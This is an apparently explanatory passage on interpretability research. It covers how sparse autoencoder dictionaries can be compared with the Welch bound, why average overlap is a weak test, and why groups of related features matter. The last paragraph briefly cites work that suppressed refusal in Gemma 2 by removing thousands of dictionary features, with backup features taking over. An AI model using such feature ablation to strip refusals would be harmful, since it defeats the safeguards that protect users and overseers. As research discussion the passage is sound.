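To find the features of a real model, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, or dictionary. If superposition drove features towards an ETF, one could check a dictionary by comparing the overlaps between its directions with the Welch bound. But there is little reason to expect the largest overlap to be near the bound, since it stays far above it even in toy models with interchangeable features.

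The average overlap is a poor test for the opposite reason, because very different dictionaries can pass it. Large sets of random directions nearly reach the lowest possible average, and a highly structured dictionary can reach it exactly. One such dictionary divides 768 dimensions into 384 perpendicular planes and places seven evenly spaced unit vectors in each, like the days of the week around a circle. The resulting 2,688 vectors form a tight frame, so their root-mean-square overlap equals the Welch bound of 0.0305. Their largest overlap is 0.90, about thirty times the bound.

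The measurements published so far, such as those by Liu and colleagues, are mostly averages and mostly cover output weights. Comparisons of recovered dictionaries with the Welch bound are hard to find. Ivanov and colleagues tested their theory of feature geometry in toy models.

A more informative measurement would compare the overlap of two features with how often they are active together. If unrelated features merely share space, large overlaps should occur mainly between features that are rarely active together. Groups of related features, like the days of the week, should lie in a common subspace, with overlaps that reflect how their members are related.

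Groups may also matter more than single directions when changing a model's behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2025) on refusal in the language model Gemma 2. The intervention in that work required removing 2,538 dictionary features, and "backup" features became active when others were suppressed. A dictionary method that penalised every large overlap would come closer to the Welch bound, but it would also tend to break up such groups.
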